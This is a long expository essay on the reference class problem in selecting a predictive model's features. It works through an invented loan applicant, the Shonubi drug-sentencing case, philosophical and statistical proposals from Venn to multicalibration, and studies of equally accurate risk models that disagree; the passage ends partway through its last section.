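# The reference class problem in choosing which features a model may use

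## How a list of features fixes a reference class

The reference class problem arises when someone applies statistics about groups to a single case. A person belongs to many groups, the outcome in question is more common in some than in others, and the figures alone are not enough to determine which group's rate applies to the person. The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century, and the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it. Lenders, insurers, employers and criminal courts now face it in practice because they use models that score individuals, and whoever builds such a model has to decide which facts about a person it may use.

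A feature is a recorded fact about a case, such as a borrower's age or a defendant's past arrests, and the feature list is the set of features that a model may use. A predictive model is a rule that turns a case's features into an estimate. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer fits a rule to past cases with recorded features and outcomes, then applies it to new cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A risk score is a number produced by the model that people read as the probability that a particular person will have the outcome. A threshold turns the score into a decision, such as refusing every loan above a certain risk.

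The estimate for a new case comes from the outcomes of a group of past cases, called the reference class.

### Cells and rates

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, pictures the records as a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature. If some columns are hidden, rows that differ only in those columns become indistinguishable. A cell is a group of rows with the same entries in every remaining column. With $k$ yes-or-no features there are at most $2^k$ cells, and fewer if some combinations never occur. For example, nobody under 30 has held the same job for 35 years. The simplest predictive model uses a new person's cell as the reference class and returns the share of past cases in it that had the outcome.

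Doctors work this way when they consult risk tables. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that this figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who sorted their patients into other categories could have looked up a different number.

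The choice of features can change an estimate. In an invented example, a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 1,000 defaulted. The records contain two features, job type and age.

| Defaults among past borrowers | Under 30 | 30 or older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 60 of 500 (12%) | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 360 of 2,000 (18%) |
| Employed | 375 of 2,500 (15%) | 265 of 5,500 (4.8%) | 640 of 8,000 (8%) |
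| All job types | 435 of 3,000 (14.5%) | 565 of 7,000 (8.1%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |

Ana, who is self-employed and under 30, applies for a loan. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%.

| Feature list | Ana's reference class | Her estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | all 10,000 borrowers | 10% | accept |
| Job type only | 2,000 self-employed borrowers | 18% | refuse |
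| Age only | 3,000 borrowers under 30 | 14.5% | accept |
| Job type and age | 500 self-employed borrowers under 30 | 12% | accept |

Ana is the same applicant with the same prospects in every row, but she is denied the loan under one of the four lists. The 12% and 18% figures are each sound for their own group, and chance variation in the records doesn't explain the difference between them. With 500 borrowers in the smallest group, the usual 95% margin of error around 12% runs from about 9% to 15%, while the margin around 18% runs from about 16% to 20%.

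Her estimate rises from 10% to 18% when the lender adds job type to the list, then falls to 12% when the lender adds age. Taken separately, self-employment and youth each go with more default than average. But in these records, youth goes with more default among employees and less among the self-employed. A list with only one of the two features cannot show this difference.

The lender also can't use calibration to pick a list, because all four models are calibrated on these records. A model is calibrated if, among the people who receive a score of $r$, a share $r$ have the outcome. For example, the model that uses only job type assigns 18% to 2,000 people, and 360 of them, exactly 18%, defaulted.

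### Why flexible models do not escape

Few modern models are plain look-up tables, because too many cells would have too few people in them. With ten yes-or-no features, the lender's 10,000 borrowers are spread over as many as 1,024 cells, an average of about ten per cell. With twenty features, there are more than a million possible cells, and at least 99% of them are empty. According to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), an analysis of risk assessment tools in criminal justice, each added predictor narrows the group behind a person's score and makes the estimate less certain. Franklin notes that when the ideal cell is too small to use, only the wider classes that share some of its features remain, and their rates usually differ.

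Flexible models deal with thin cells by borrowing from nearby ones. Many of them compute, in effect, a weighted average of past outcomes,

$$\hat{p}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if past borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_i(x)$ is larger the more that borrower resembles the new applicant $x$. The look-up table is the special case in which everyone in the applicant's cell has the same weight and everyone outside it has none. Suppose the lender instead gives full weight to borrowers who match Ana on both features, half weight to those who match her on one, and none to the rest. The weighted defaults come to 60 + 150 + 187.5 = 397.5, the weighted number of borrowers to 500 + 750 + 1,250 = 2,500, and Ana's estimate to 15.9%. The lender now refuses her with both features on the list.

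Some of the most widely used methods work on this principle, though their weights are harder to see. A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of questions about their features. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) explains that the tree's prediction is the average outcome of the past cases that end up in the same final branch. A random forest averages many such trees, so its prediction is also a weighted average of past outcomes. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) extends the point to boosting, which builds a prediction from many small models in sequence. These are all nearest-neighbour methods in which the training data determine how the distance between two people is measured.

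A fitted model improves on a fixed table because nobody has to decide in advance how much age matters. If age turns out to matter little, the model will treat a borrower of 25 and a borrower of 60 as close neighbours. But it can only use recorded differences to measure the distance between two people. Any fixed rule gives applicants with identical entries on the feature list identical scores, whatever the algorithm. Without job type on the list, Ana has the same entries as every other applicant under 30, and more computing power will not distinguish them.

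A list of features does less to fix the reference class as it grows longer. When a model uses thousands of features, nearly everyone has a unique combination of values, so the comparison group depends mostly on the fitted measure of distance. The list still limits which groups are possible.

### What the list leaves open

A feature list fixes which people a model can tell apart, but not the scores it gives them. Ana's 15.9% already showed this, and a score can differ much more from the default rate in her cell. A scorecard might add one fixed amount of risk for self-employment and another for youth. Fitted to the lender's records by least squares, it gives Ana 23.2%, higher than the default rate of any group she belongs to. The scorecard assumes that the risk of being both young and self-employed is the sum of the two amounts, which is false in these records. An analyst would probably spot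 the misfit with 500 people in Ana's cell, but nobody could with five.

Höltgen generalizes this, arguing that every probability depends on an abstraction (what one records about the situation) and a predictor (the function that turns the record into a number). His example is a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). Even with that description fixed, different mortality tables can give different chances that he will live to 61.

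Mortality tables differ partly because they cover different people. A model's predictions likewise depend on its training population, the pool of past cases from which it learns. Someone has to choose this pool before the feature list can divide it. If the lender's 10,000 loans had all fallen due in a recession, every percentage in the table would probably be higher, even with the same two features. A lender's own records also contain no outcomes for the applicants it turned away. *Forks Over Knives* observes that earlier decisions about record-keeping determine how finely anyone can later divide the cases. A lender that never asked for dates of birth, for example, cannot calculate Ana's 12%.

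Choosing the outcome to predict is also separate from choosing the features. Someone must decide whether a payment three months late counts as a default, just as a forecaster must decide how much drizzle counts as rain. Baumann describes a widely used American algorithm that was meant to find patients with high medical needs. Its developers had it predict healthcare costs as a stand-in for needs, and as a result it favoured white patients over Black patients. A different feature list might have improved the predictions, but the algorithm would still have predicted costs rather than needs.

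Finally, whether the choice of list affects the lender's decision also depends on the threshold. A lender that refused only above 20% would accept Ana under all four lists in the table.

### Venn, Reichenbach and the single case

Venn observed that any individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His recurring example was John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, and he asked how likely Smith was to live to 61. Sometimes one class contains another, as the class of self-employed borrowers contains those under 30. Venn thought this was the mild form of the problem, because one can narrow the class until there are too few cases to trust.

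The problem is worse when the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn supposed that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira and nine out of ten consumptives benefit from it, and asked whether Smith, a consumptive Englishman, should go. We may suspect that the state of a man's lungs matters more to his health than his birthplace does, but we can't learn that from the two statistics. It would be rational to collect figures on consumptive Englishmen. Without them, Venn considered the question indeterminate. He denied that the two figures contradict each other, since each is true of its own group, and they seem to conflict only because we want a value for Smith himself.

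He added an observation about insurance that fits Ana's lender fairly well. An office could charge Smith the rate for Englishmen or the rate for consumptives and cover its losses either way, as long as customers kept arriving in the same proportions. In practice the proportions would change, because consumptive Englishmen would learn to apply under the cheaper heading. An institution that cares only about its totals can be indifferent between two classes even when the choice matters to the individual.

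Reichenbach took up the problem in *The Theory of Probability*, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*, appeared in 1935 and in English in 1949. He understood probability in terms of frequencies, and a frequency requires a class of events. A single event has none until somebody places it in a class, and different classes yield different numbers. His example, which the blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes, is a man of forty with tuberculosis: is his chance of dying the death rate among men of forty, or the death rate among people with tuberculosis? (Reichenbach's own answer was the narrowest class with reliable statistics.)

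Höltgen, following the philosopher Alan Hájek, distinguishes metaphysical and epistemic versions of the reference class problem. The metaphysical problem is whether Smith or Ana has a true individual probability at all, one that doesn't depend on how anyone classifies them. The epistemic problem is which class to use when someone has to make an estimate.

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2014) is doubtful on the metaphysical question. He considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months. The common procedure is to choose some background variables, such as age, sex, smoking, alcohol intake and exercise, find the people in the data who match Sam on all of them, and take their death rate. The answer depends on the choice of variables and may ignore other things we know about Sam. Dawid sees no clear reason why adding variables should make the rate settle down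 to a "deep" risk, conditional on everything there is to know about Sam, and little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the group that matches Sam shrinks with every added variable until only Sam is left. The same worry applies to Ana's 12%, which comes from the finest division that the lender's records allow. A third feature could raise it again.

A reference class can also consist of one person's own results. In another of Dawid's examples, a student named Karl is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from his own record in other subjects or from the other students' failure rate in statistics, and the two estimates will typically differ.

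Whether or not a deep risk exists, the lender can't observe it in Ana and must still decide how to treat her, so it still has to choose which features to use. Höltgen argues that the reference class problem is not actually a problem, because different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases and one can choose a method that promises calibration on the sets one cares about. This is sensible advice for a decision-maker with a settled purpose, but when the people involved care about different sets, the difficulty becomes choosing among those sets. If the lender wants only to forecast its total number of defaults, any of the four lists will serve, but Ana's objection is about how she is treated as an individual.

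### What to believe and whom to blame

The choice matters partly for epistemic reasons, since it affects which estimate to believe. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviewed the problem in medicine, where doctors use such estimates to decide on care. Valid predictive methods that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks, and there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. Calibration does not remove the ambiguity. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that to interpret one person's score, one must first work out which groupings, and so which calibration facts, apply to that person. An estimate of 18% can be exactly right for self-employed borrowers as a group without settling whether to believe it about Ana.

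The other part is moral and concerns whose conduct counts against whom. Self-employed borrowers aged 30 or older accounted for 300 of the 360 defaults behind Ana's 18% estimate. If the lender uses only age, her estimate is 14.5%, and employees account for 375 of the 435 defaults behind it. Ana committed none of these defaults, but the lender decides which of them count against her by choosing the list of features. Every change to the list affects other applicants too. When the lender adds age to job type, Ana's estimate falls from 18% to 12%, while that of a self-employed applicant of 50 rises from 18% to 20%. He might accept that 20% is the better forecast and still object to having 300 other people's defaults count against him.

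## The view that statistics can select the right features

The 50-year-old self-employed applicant objects to his score but grants that 20% is the better forecast, and defenders of statistics can use that admission to support their view. Anyone can check forecasts against what happened. All four of the lender's lists are calibrated, but they differ in accuracy. One measure of accuracy is the squared gap between each past borrower's estimate and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for none), averaged over the 10,000 borrowers. This average is 0.0900 with no features, 0.0891 with age, 0.0884 with job type and 0.0864 with both. By this measure, the list with both features is best, and the lender can identify it without a moral theory.

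On this view, choosing features is a technical problem. The forecaster records every feature that might matter, uses the data to find out which ones do, and chooses the comparison group that gives the best predictions. If that works, a court or a lender can use calculation to settle a dispute in which each side would otherwise pick the group that suits it.

### Narrow classes and reliable rates

Reichenbach told forecasters to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, divide this rule into two parts. First, a forecaster should use the rate in a class as the degree of belief about a member of it: if 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, a doctor who knows only that Eric has jaundice should be 80% confident that he has hepatitis. Second, when one class lies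 inside another, the forecaster should prefer the inner one. Bacchus and colleagues don't think the rule is correct in any absolute sense, even in simple cases, but they are impressed by how widely people agree with its answers.

The rule to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics is useless without the word "reliable". In *Computing Reference Classes*, Loui (1986) describes a baseball fan who wants the probability that the New York Mets will win their next game. The fan can narrow the class from home games to home games with a particular pitcher, and keep narrowing it to "games identical to this one". The only member of that class is the game the fan is trying to predict.

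Reliability pulls the other way. If a share $p$ of $n$ past cases had the outcome, the standard error of that share (roughly, how far chance typically moves it from the long-run rate) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For Ana's cell of 500 borrowers with a 12% default rate, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many borrowers. Six more yes-or-no features, each splitting the cell evenly, would leave her with about eight past borrowers. If three of those eight had defaulted, her estimate would be 37.5%, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

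Once Ana's cell is small enough, a broader group gives a more accurate estimate of her rate, even though it is the wrong group for her. Suppose the long-run rate in her cell is 12%, and the lender instead uses the 18% rate for all self-employed borrowers. That estimate is off by six points, but the observed rate in a cell of fewer than about 30 borrowers would typically be off by more than that through chance alone.

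The philosopher Henry Kyburg turned this trade-off into a rule, which Loui implemented on a computer. Kyburg gives each class an interval for its rate instead of a single number. The forecaster uses the narrower class unless its interval contains the broader one's. With 500 borrowers in Ana's cell, the interval of 9% to 15% does not contain the 16% to 20% interval for all self-employed borrowers, so the lender uses the narrower class and accepts her. With eight borrowers and three defaults, a standard 95% interval runs from about 14% to 69%. This contains the broader class's interval, so her estimate returns to about 18% and the lender refuses her.

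The American philosopher Wesley Salmon added a condition about which divisions are worth making. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, gives his definition: within a class $A$, a property $C$ is statistically relevant to an outcome $B$ if

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

The forecaster should divide $A$ by every relevant property and by no irrelevant one. A class is homogeneous when no further relevant division is possible, and Salmon recommends the broadest homogeneous class that contains the individual. Irrelevant divisions only waste data. If the lender split Ana's cell by whether borrowers were born on odd or even dates, only 250 comparable cases would remain, and the standard error would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points.

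Salmon's condition also helps with classes that overlap without one containing the other, which Reichenbach's rule cannot rank. Buchholz's example, from Hájek, is men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair. Salmon's condition at least gives a forecaster a reason to ignore hair colour when it makes no difference to the outcome.

In practice, though, every division of a finite set of records produces some difference in rates. Ana's odd-dated and even-dated neighbours could easily differ by three points by chance. The forecaster needs statistical methods to tell such differences from real ones.

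### The smuggler and the toll collectors

On December 10, 1991, a customs inspector at John F. Kennedy International Airport questioned Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen living in New Jersey, on his return from Lagos. An X-ray showed foreign bodies in his digestive tract, and he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him. Judge Cardamone (1993) set out the evidence of earlier smuggling in *United States v. Shonubi*. Shonubi's work records showed absences for eight trips, but his passport recorded only five. He earned $12,000 a year as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and each ticket to Nigeria cost at least $900.

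Federal sentencing guidelines tied Shonubi's prison term to the total quantity of heroin he had imported, including heroin that prosecutors had never charged him with importing. Nobody had weighed what he carried on his seven earlier trips, so the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied the 427.4 grams from the last trip by eight and sentenced him to 151 months for 3,419.2 grams. The last load alone would have put him in a range of 78 to 97 months. In 1993 the appeal court rejected the calculation as "surmise and conjecture". It accepted that he had smuggled heroin on the earlier trips, but it required "specific evidence" of how much, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

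Weinstein's first estimate had in effect used the narrowest possible class, Shonubi himself, with a single recorded load. For the second, he widened the class by obtaining reports on 117 Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at JFK over the period of the eight trips. The government's expert found that they had carried 432.1 grams on average, as Judge Newman (1997) recounts in *United States v. Shonubi*. The expert also had a computer draw seven of the 117 loads at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. From the results, he estimated a 75% probability that Shonubi's seven trips came to more than 2,712.6 grams.

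Court-appointed experts used the same 117 couriers but reached a much lower estimate, because they assumed that couriers learn to carry more with practice. They set Shonubi's first load at the smallest in the records and his last at 427.4 grams, then estimated the loads in between. Depending on how quickly they assumed he learned, the total for all eight trips was 1,930 or 1,479 grams. Seven loads of average size plus the known one would have come to about 3,450 grams, above the sentencing guidelines' 3,000-gram threshold. One reference class thus supported estimates on both sides of the threshold, because the experts disagreed about how to use it. Weinstein found a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams, but an increase for perjury, which the appeal court had required, kept the sentencing range the same, and he again imposed 151 months.

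Shonubi was compared with Nigerian couriers at JFK, but he could also have been compared with all couriers at JFK or with Nigerian couriers at every airport. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001) made the case a standard example of the reference class problem in *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*. As Buchholz reports their criticism, Shonubi also belonged to the classes of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge and of all airline passengers, and each would have produced a very different estimate. Adding descriptions until few people satisfy all of them does not help either. Colyvan and his colleagues ask for a class so homogeneous that another description would make no significant difference to the predicted quantity.

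The point about toll collectors is the weaker part of this criticism. Once a court has accepted that Shonubi smuggled heroin on all eight trips, figures on toll collectors who never smuggled anything have no bearing on how much he carried, and Salmon's test would explain why. The demand for homogeneity is harder to meet. Shonubi had told an agent that he owned the heroin, and a courier with his own stock might carry a different amount from a hired one. A more serious problem is that the 117 couriers were all caught, while Shonubi was not caught on the seven trips in question. If heavier loads lead to more arrests, the figures for the 117 overstate what he carried. Undetected trips would be the best match for his earlier ones, but officers at JFK could have no records of the weights carried on them.

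The appeal court rejected the second estimate in 1997. Newman wrote that the court required evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, and the reports concerned 117 other people. Weinstein had pointed out that the figure of 427.4 grams was itself an extrapolation, since a chemist had weighed the heroin in only four of the 103 balloons. Newman answered that those four came from Shonubi. He also cited the defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, who noted that the chemist had picked the balloons at random, but nobody had picked the eighth trip at random to represent the other seven. Newman added that this objection applied especially to the 117 arrested couriers. The final sentence was 97 months. In *United States v. Pauling* (2019), the Second Circuit still required specific evidence of drug quantity, or evidence from which a jury could logically infer it.

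### Choosing a class as choosing a model

The legal scholar Edward Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, used Shonubi's case to argue that courts can choose between reference classes on statistical grounds. He worried that litigants could manipulate the choice. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, a preview of the essay, he imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. With an illustrative risk of 3 in 1,000 after exposure, she succeeds if the background risk was 1 in 1,000 and fails if it was 2 in 1,000. She will propose women under 50 with no family history of cancer as the comparison, and the defendant will point out that she smokes. A jury would find a class of women who own blue handbags and like sushi absurd, but no competent lawyer will offer one. Both sides will offer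 plausible classes, and intuition is of little use in choosing between them.

Cheng's answer is that choosing a reference class and choosing a statistical model are the same task. Each feature that defines the class corresponds to a variable in a model. Too broad a class resembles a model that is too simple to capture a real pattern. Too narrow a class resembles an overfitted model, which has followed the accidents of its data so closely that it does worse on new cases. Statisticians already have criteria for finding the balance, and the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

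$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L.$$

Here $k$ is the number of quantities that the analyst estimates from the data, and $L$ is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed outcomes. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest AIC. A better fit raises $L$ and lowers the score, while each extra quantity adds 2. On average, a model with $k$ estimated quantities fits its own data better than fresh data from the same source, by about $k$ units of $\ln L$, and the penalty corrects for this.

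The lender can apply this to Ana. The number of quantities is the number of separate default rates in each model. The last two columns of scores are for a much smaller archive with the same proportions, even where this gives fractions of a borrower.

| Feature list | $k$ | AIC, 10,000 borrowers | AIC, 150 borrowers | AIC, 100 borrowers | Ana's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 1 | 6,503.7 | 99.5 | **67.0** | 10% |
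| Age only | 2 | 6,414.8 | 100.2 | 68.1 | 14.5% |
| Job type only | 2 | 6,349.9 | **99.2** | 67.5 | 18% |
| Job type and age | 4 | **6,114.1** | 99.6 | 69.1 | 12% |

With 10,000 borrowers the full list wins easily. This is a success for Cheng's proposal, since calibration could not separate the four lists. In the small archives the scores are so close that a careful statistician would call them ties. A lender that always chose the list with the lowest score would give Ana 10% with 100 records, 18% with 150 and 12% with 10,000, so it would accept her, refuse her and accept her again as its archive grew, though nothing about her had changed. Each choice is still defensible as a guess about which model will predict best overall.

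Because the criterion judges features by overall fit, it can leave out a feature that few people have, even if their outcomes differ. Suppose 20 of the 500 borrowers in Ana's cell had held a professional licence, and only one of them defaulted. Their default rate is 5%, less than half of the cell's 12%. But adding a separate rate for them improves $2 \ln L$ by only about 1.2, and the penalty is 2, so the licence stays off the list. Leaving it off is right if the aim is to avoid fitting noise, but it also means that a feature must make a difference to many people, or a very large difference to a few, to be included.

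Cheng also stresses that nobody knows how to find the single best model of a phenomenon, so a court can only compare the reference classes that the parties propose. He thinks this is enough, because judges and juries have to decide which side has the better case, not find the truth about reference classes in general. This is a fair point about a lawsuit with two well-funded sides. But the better of two proposals can still be a poor one, and a loan applicant usually doesn't propose a reference class.

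An analyst can compare AIC scores only between models of the same outcomes, so comparing two reference classes requires records that cover both. Weinstein's 117 reports covered Nigerians at JFK, so nobody could have used them alone to compare that class with couriers of every nationality.

### The intersection of the relevant features

Franklin, replying to Cheng, argues that the solution is simpler. Statisticians who search large databases already use feature selection, a family of methods for finding which columns of a table help to predict an outcome. He thinks this "largely solves the reference class problem", because once the relevant features are known, the right class is all the cases that share those features with the individual.

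On this view, a feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome being predicted. The colour of a traffic light is relevant to whether it is safe to go, unlike the colour of the car ahead. A feature is redundant if other features already carry its information. To value a house, an analyst might start with thousands of recorded facts and keep a small set, such as size and neighbourhood, that predicts prices about as well as all of them. Some features matter only in combination, so testing them one at a time can miss them. Franklin hopes such cases are rare and notes that algorithms exist to search for sets of features.

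He also doubts that simplicity deserves the weight Cheng gives it. Penalizing extra quantities works well in physics, where simple laws are common, but there is less reason to expect simple models in economics. Other methods ignore the number of quantities and require only that predictions vary smoothly between similar cases. An analyst can choose how much smoothing to apply by cross-validation, which means leaving out some of the data, predicting it from the rest, and checking how accurate the predictions are. This supports the general view, which doesn't depend on any one formula. A lender could set aside a tenth of its records, fit all four models to the remainder, and see which best predicts the records it set aside.

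Franklin's procedure fails when there are no data on the intersection of the relevant features. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Barker, Jones is a Texan and a philosopher. 99% of Texans are millionaires and 1% of philosophers are, but there are no data on Texan philosophers. Both features are plainly relevant, so the right class is Texan philosophers, the one with no statistics. Franklin says this problem is unsolved. The parties may be left arguing about whether being a Texan or being a philosopher has more to do with wealth.

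Reichenbach's advice in such cases was to collect more data. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, replies that a forecaster can do better than wait. If the rates in the two classes are $r_1$ and $r_2$, he proposes

$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)}.$$

The formula comes from imagining pairs of people, one from each class, and keeping only those in which both have the outcome or neither does. It gives the share of the kept pairs in which both have it. For Jones that share is 50%, which seems reasonable when the evidence is evenly opposed.

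Ana's case allows a harder test, because the lender has data on the overlap and can check the answer. Suppose it knew only that 18% of self-employed borrowers and 14.5% of borrowers under 30 default. Thorn's formula puts her risk of default at 3.6%, far below the 10% average for all borrowers, even though both of her groups default more often than average. This happens because the formula treats 50% as neutral, so any lower rate counts as evidence against default. A common alternative treats the overall rate of 10% as neutral and assumes that the two features are independent among defaulters and among non-defaulters. It gives 25%. The lender's records show that the actual rate for self-employed borrowers under 30 is 12%. Both formulas have to assume how job type and age combine, because the two separate rates contain no information about that.

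### Deep networks and very long lists

Empty cells are normal in modern data. Buchholz argues that, as a result, both Cheng's and Franklin's proposals fail wherever there are many relevant features and fewer cases than features. A conventional model overfits if the analyst keeps every relevant feature, but removing enough features to prevent overfitting means dropping relevant ones, so the class is no longer homogeneous.

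He thinks deep neural networks sometimes escape the dilemma. A deep network passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them until the predictions fit the data. Experiments that Buchholz cites found that a network flexible enough to fit every training case exactly can still do well on new ones, contrary to the traditional account. As a network grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as traditionally expected, until it can fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

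Buchholz argues, in Reichenbach's and Salmon's terms, that a trained network can use a reference class that is narrow, reliable and homogeneous all at once. Thousands of features make the class very narrow, and large datasets make it reliable. Training reduces the error until the network has taken every relevant feature into account, since otherwise the error could fall further. The usual training method also tends to find solutions with small weights, which reduces the influence of irrelevant features. Buchholz says the argument doesn't hold if training stops short of the best fit, or if the network is unreliable, as some are when tiny changes to the input cause errors.

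Strong evidence shows that large networks predict well, and it refutes the idea that a long list of features must ruin a forecast. The inference from good prediction to Salmon's homogeneity is less secure. A model with small weights can still use many features. If two columns contain identical information, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives half the weight to each, whereas Salmon and Franklin would drop one. And with thousands of features, the narrow class contains almost nobody but the person in question, so the network's prediction must still depend on data from people who differ from that person.

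Buchholz's main example, image recognition, favours his view. A photograph of a cat usually contains enough information to establish that it shows a cat, and a person can check the answer for that photograph, whereas an application form does not contain enough to establish whether Ana will repay. Buchholz also says explicitly that he is concerned with predicting outcomes and leaves aside the older problem of assigning a probability to an individual, but a lender that sets its threshold at 15% needs that probability.

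### Relevance and permission

All these methods choose among features that somebody has already recorded. Salmon recognized this problem and distinguished a class that is homogeneous as far as anyone knows from one that is actually homogeneous. An analyst can reach only the first kind, and it is easier to reach when fewer features have been recorded. A lender that had recorded only job type could truthfully report that 18% was the best estimate its data allowed for Ana.

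Franklin allows for knowledge from outside the data. Experts or witnesses can testify that a feature matters, and lawyers can cross-examine them. Shonubi's case depended heavily on such knowledge. The feature that most obviously set the comparison group apart was nationality, and records of 117 Nigerians cannot show whether nationality affected the size of a load. Franklin says only that there was a reasonable prior belief that being a Nigerian drug mule was relevant.

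If someone had collected the missing data and found that Nigerian couriers did carry more than others, every method in this section would favour keeping nationality as a feature. Shonubi's estimated total, and perhaps his prison term, would then have gone up because of his citizenship. Someone could accept the correlation and still think this wrong. The Akaike criterion takes into account only fit and complexity, so it cannot determine whether a court may hold a man's nationality against him.

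Weinstein trusted statistical evidence more than the appeal court did, but even he separated the question of whether evidence is informative from the question of whether the law should allow it. In his last opinion in *United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein (1997) attacked the appeal court's demand for specific evidence because American rules admit anything that makes a disputed fact more or less probable, unless some other law excludes it. But he accepted that lawmakers may restrict proof for reasons of policy. For example, the Constitution requires two witnesses to the same act, or a confession in open court, for a treason conviction, however persuasive other evidence might be. He objected that the appeal court could point to no such policy. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, defends the rule on the policy ground of respect for personal autonomy, and agrees that adopting it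 is a political decision, not a scientific finding.

A defender of the statistical view can accept all this and take a more modest position, that others should decide which features are permissible and statisticians should choose among those. Statisticians can also measure the effect of excluding a feature. If a law forbade the lender to use age, its average squared error would rise from 0.0864 to 0.0884. At the 15% threshold, it would also turn away every self-employed applicant under 30, though 440 of the 500 such borrowers in its records repaid. The lender cannot calculate from its records whether protecting people from judgments based on their age is worth that many mistaken refusals.

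## The view that the problem shrinks when many people are scored

None of the methods for selecting features found a single correct class for Ana. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, accept that no purely statistical method can find one, but they argue that this matters less when an institution scores thousands of people. They distinguish the individual reference class problem, which concerns a single forecast such as Ana's, from the reference class problem at scale, which concerns whole models. The problem at scale would arise if two models fit the evidence equally well but gave a large share of applicants different scores.

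Roth and Tolbert argue that the second problem is easier than the first, even though it involves many applicants instead of one. Ana will repay or default only once, so nobody can test whether 12% or 18% was right for her. But if two models disagree about 2,000 past borrowers, the lender can count how many defaulted, which will show that at least one model was wrong about the group.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

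Model multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but give the same person different predictions. This can happen because accuracy is an average over everyone, so two models can each be wrong about a third of all cases without being wrong about the same third.

One reason the same person can get different scores is the choice of variables. *Forks Over Knives* points out that a slight change to the rule for admitting variables can change which ones a model uses, and so the scores it produces. It also describes *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case in which one tool rated a man's risk of another sexual offence as high and a second rated it as average. The tools use three and five risk categories, so part of the conflict may lie in the labels. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, report a comparison of three heart-disease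 scores that use similar risk factors but come from different datasets. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

The most detailed recent measurement comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will return after release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 alternative scoring rules from the tool's 43 features. The rules were about equally accurate on past cases but weighted the features quite differently. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two rules drawn at random gave the same classification 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same classification for nearly 70% of the people. The classification of the other 30% or so depended on the rule, and most of these people were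 close to the cutoff.

By Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models that are each wrong about a third of the time could agree only 55% of the time, if their errors were spread as evenly as possible over the population. The rules in Catalonia agreed much more often because they mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that this may be partly because they accepted only rules with similar error rates across demographic groups, and none that raised a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation. Earlier studies without such restrictions often found more disagreement.

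Roth and Tolbert also use multiplicity against Buchholz's argument about neural networks. They reply that if training led networks to the right class, equally accurate networks would not disagree as often as they do. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) traces some patients' predictions solely to the random seed, the number that initializes the random steps in training.

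### Consistency with many groups at once

Roth and Tolbert call a model $f$ consistent with a reference class $S$, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if its average score in the class is close to the observed rate there:

$$\left|\,\text{average of } f \text{ in } S \;-\; \text{observed rate in } S\,\right| \le \epsilon.$$

A model is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is consistent with every class in the collection. The classes may overlap, and one of them may be "everyone to whom the model gives 20%", so ordinary calibration is a special case. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 and proved that a developer can always build such a model. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, but it also grows as the smallest class gets rarer.

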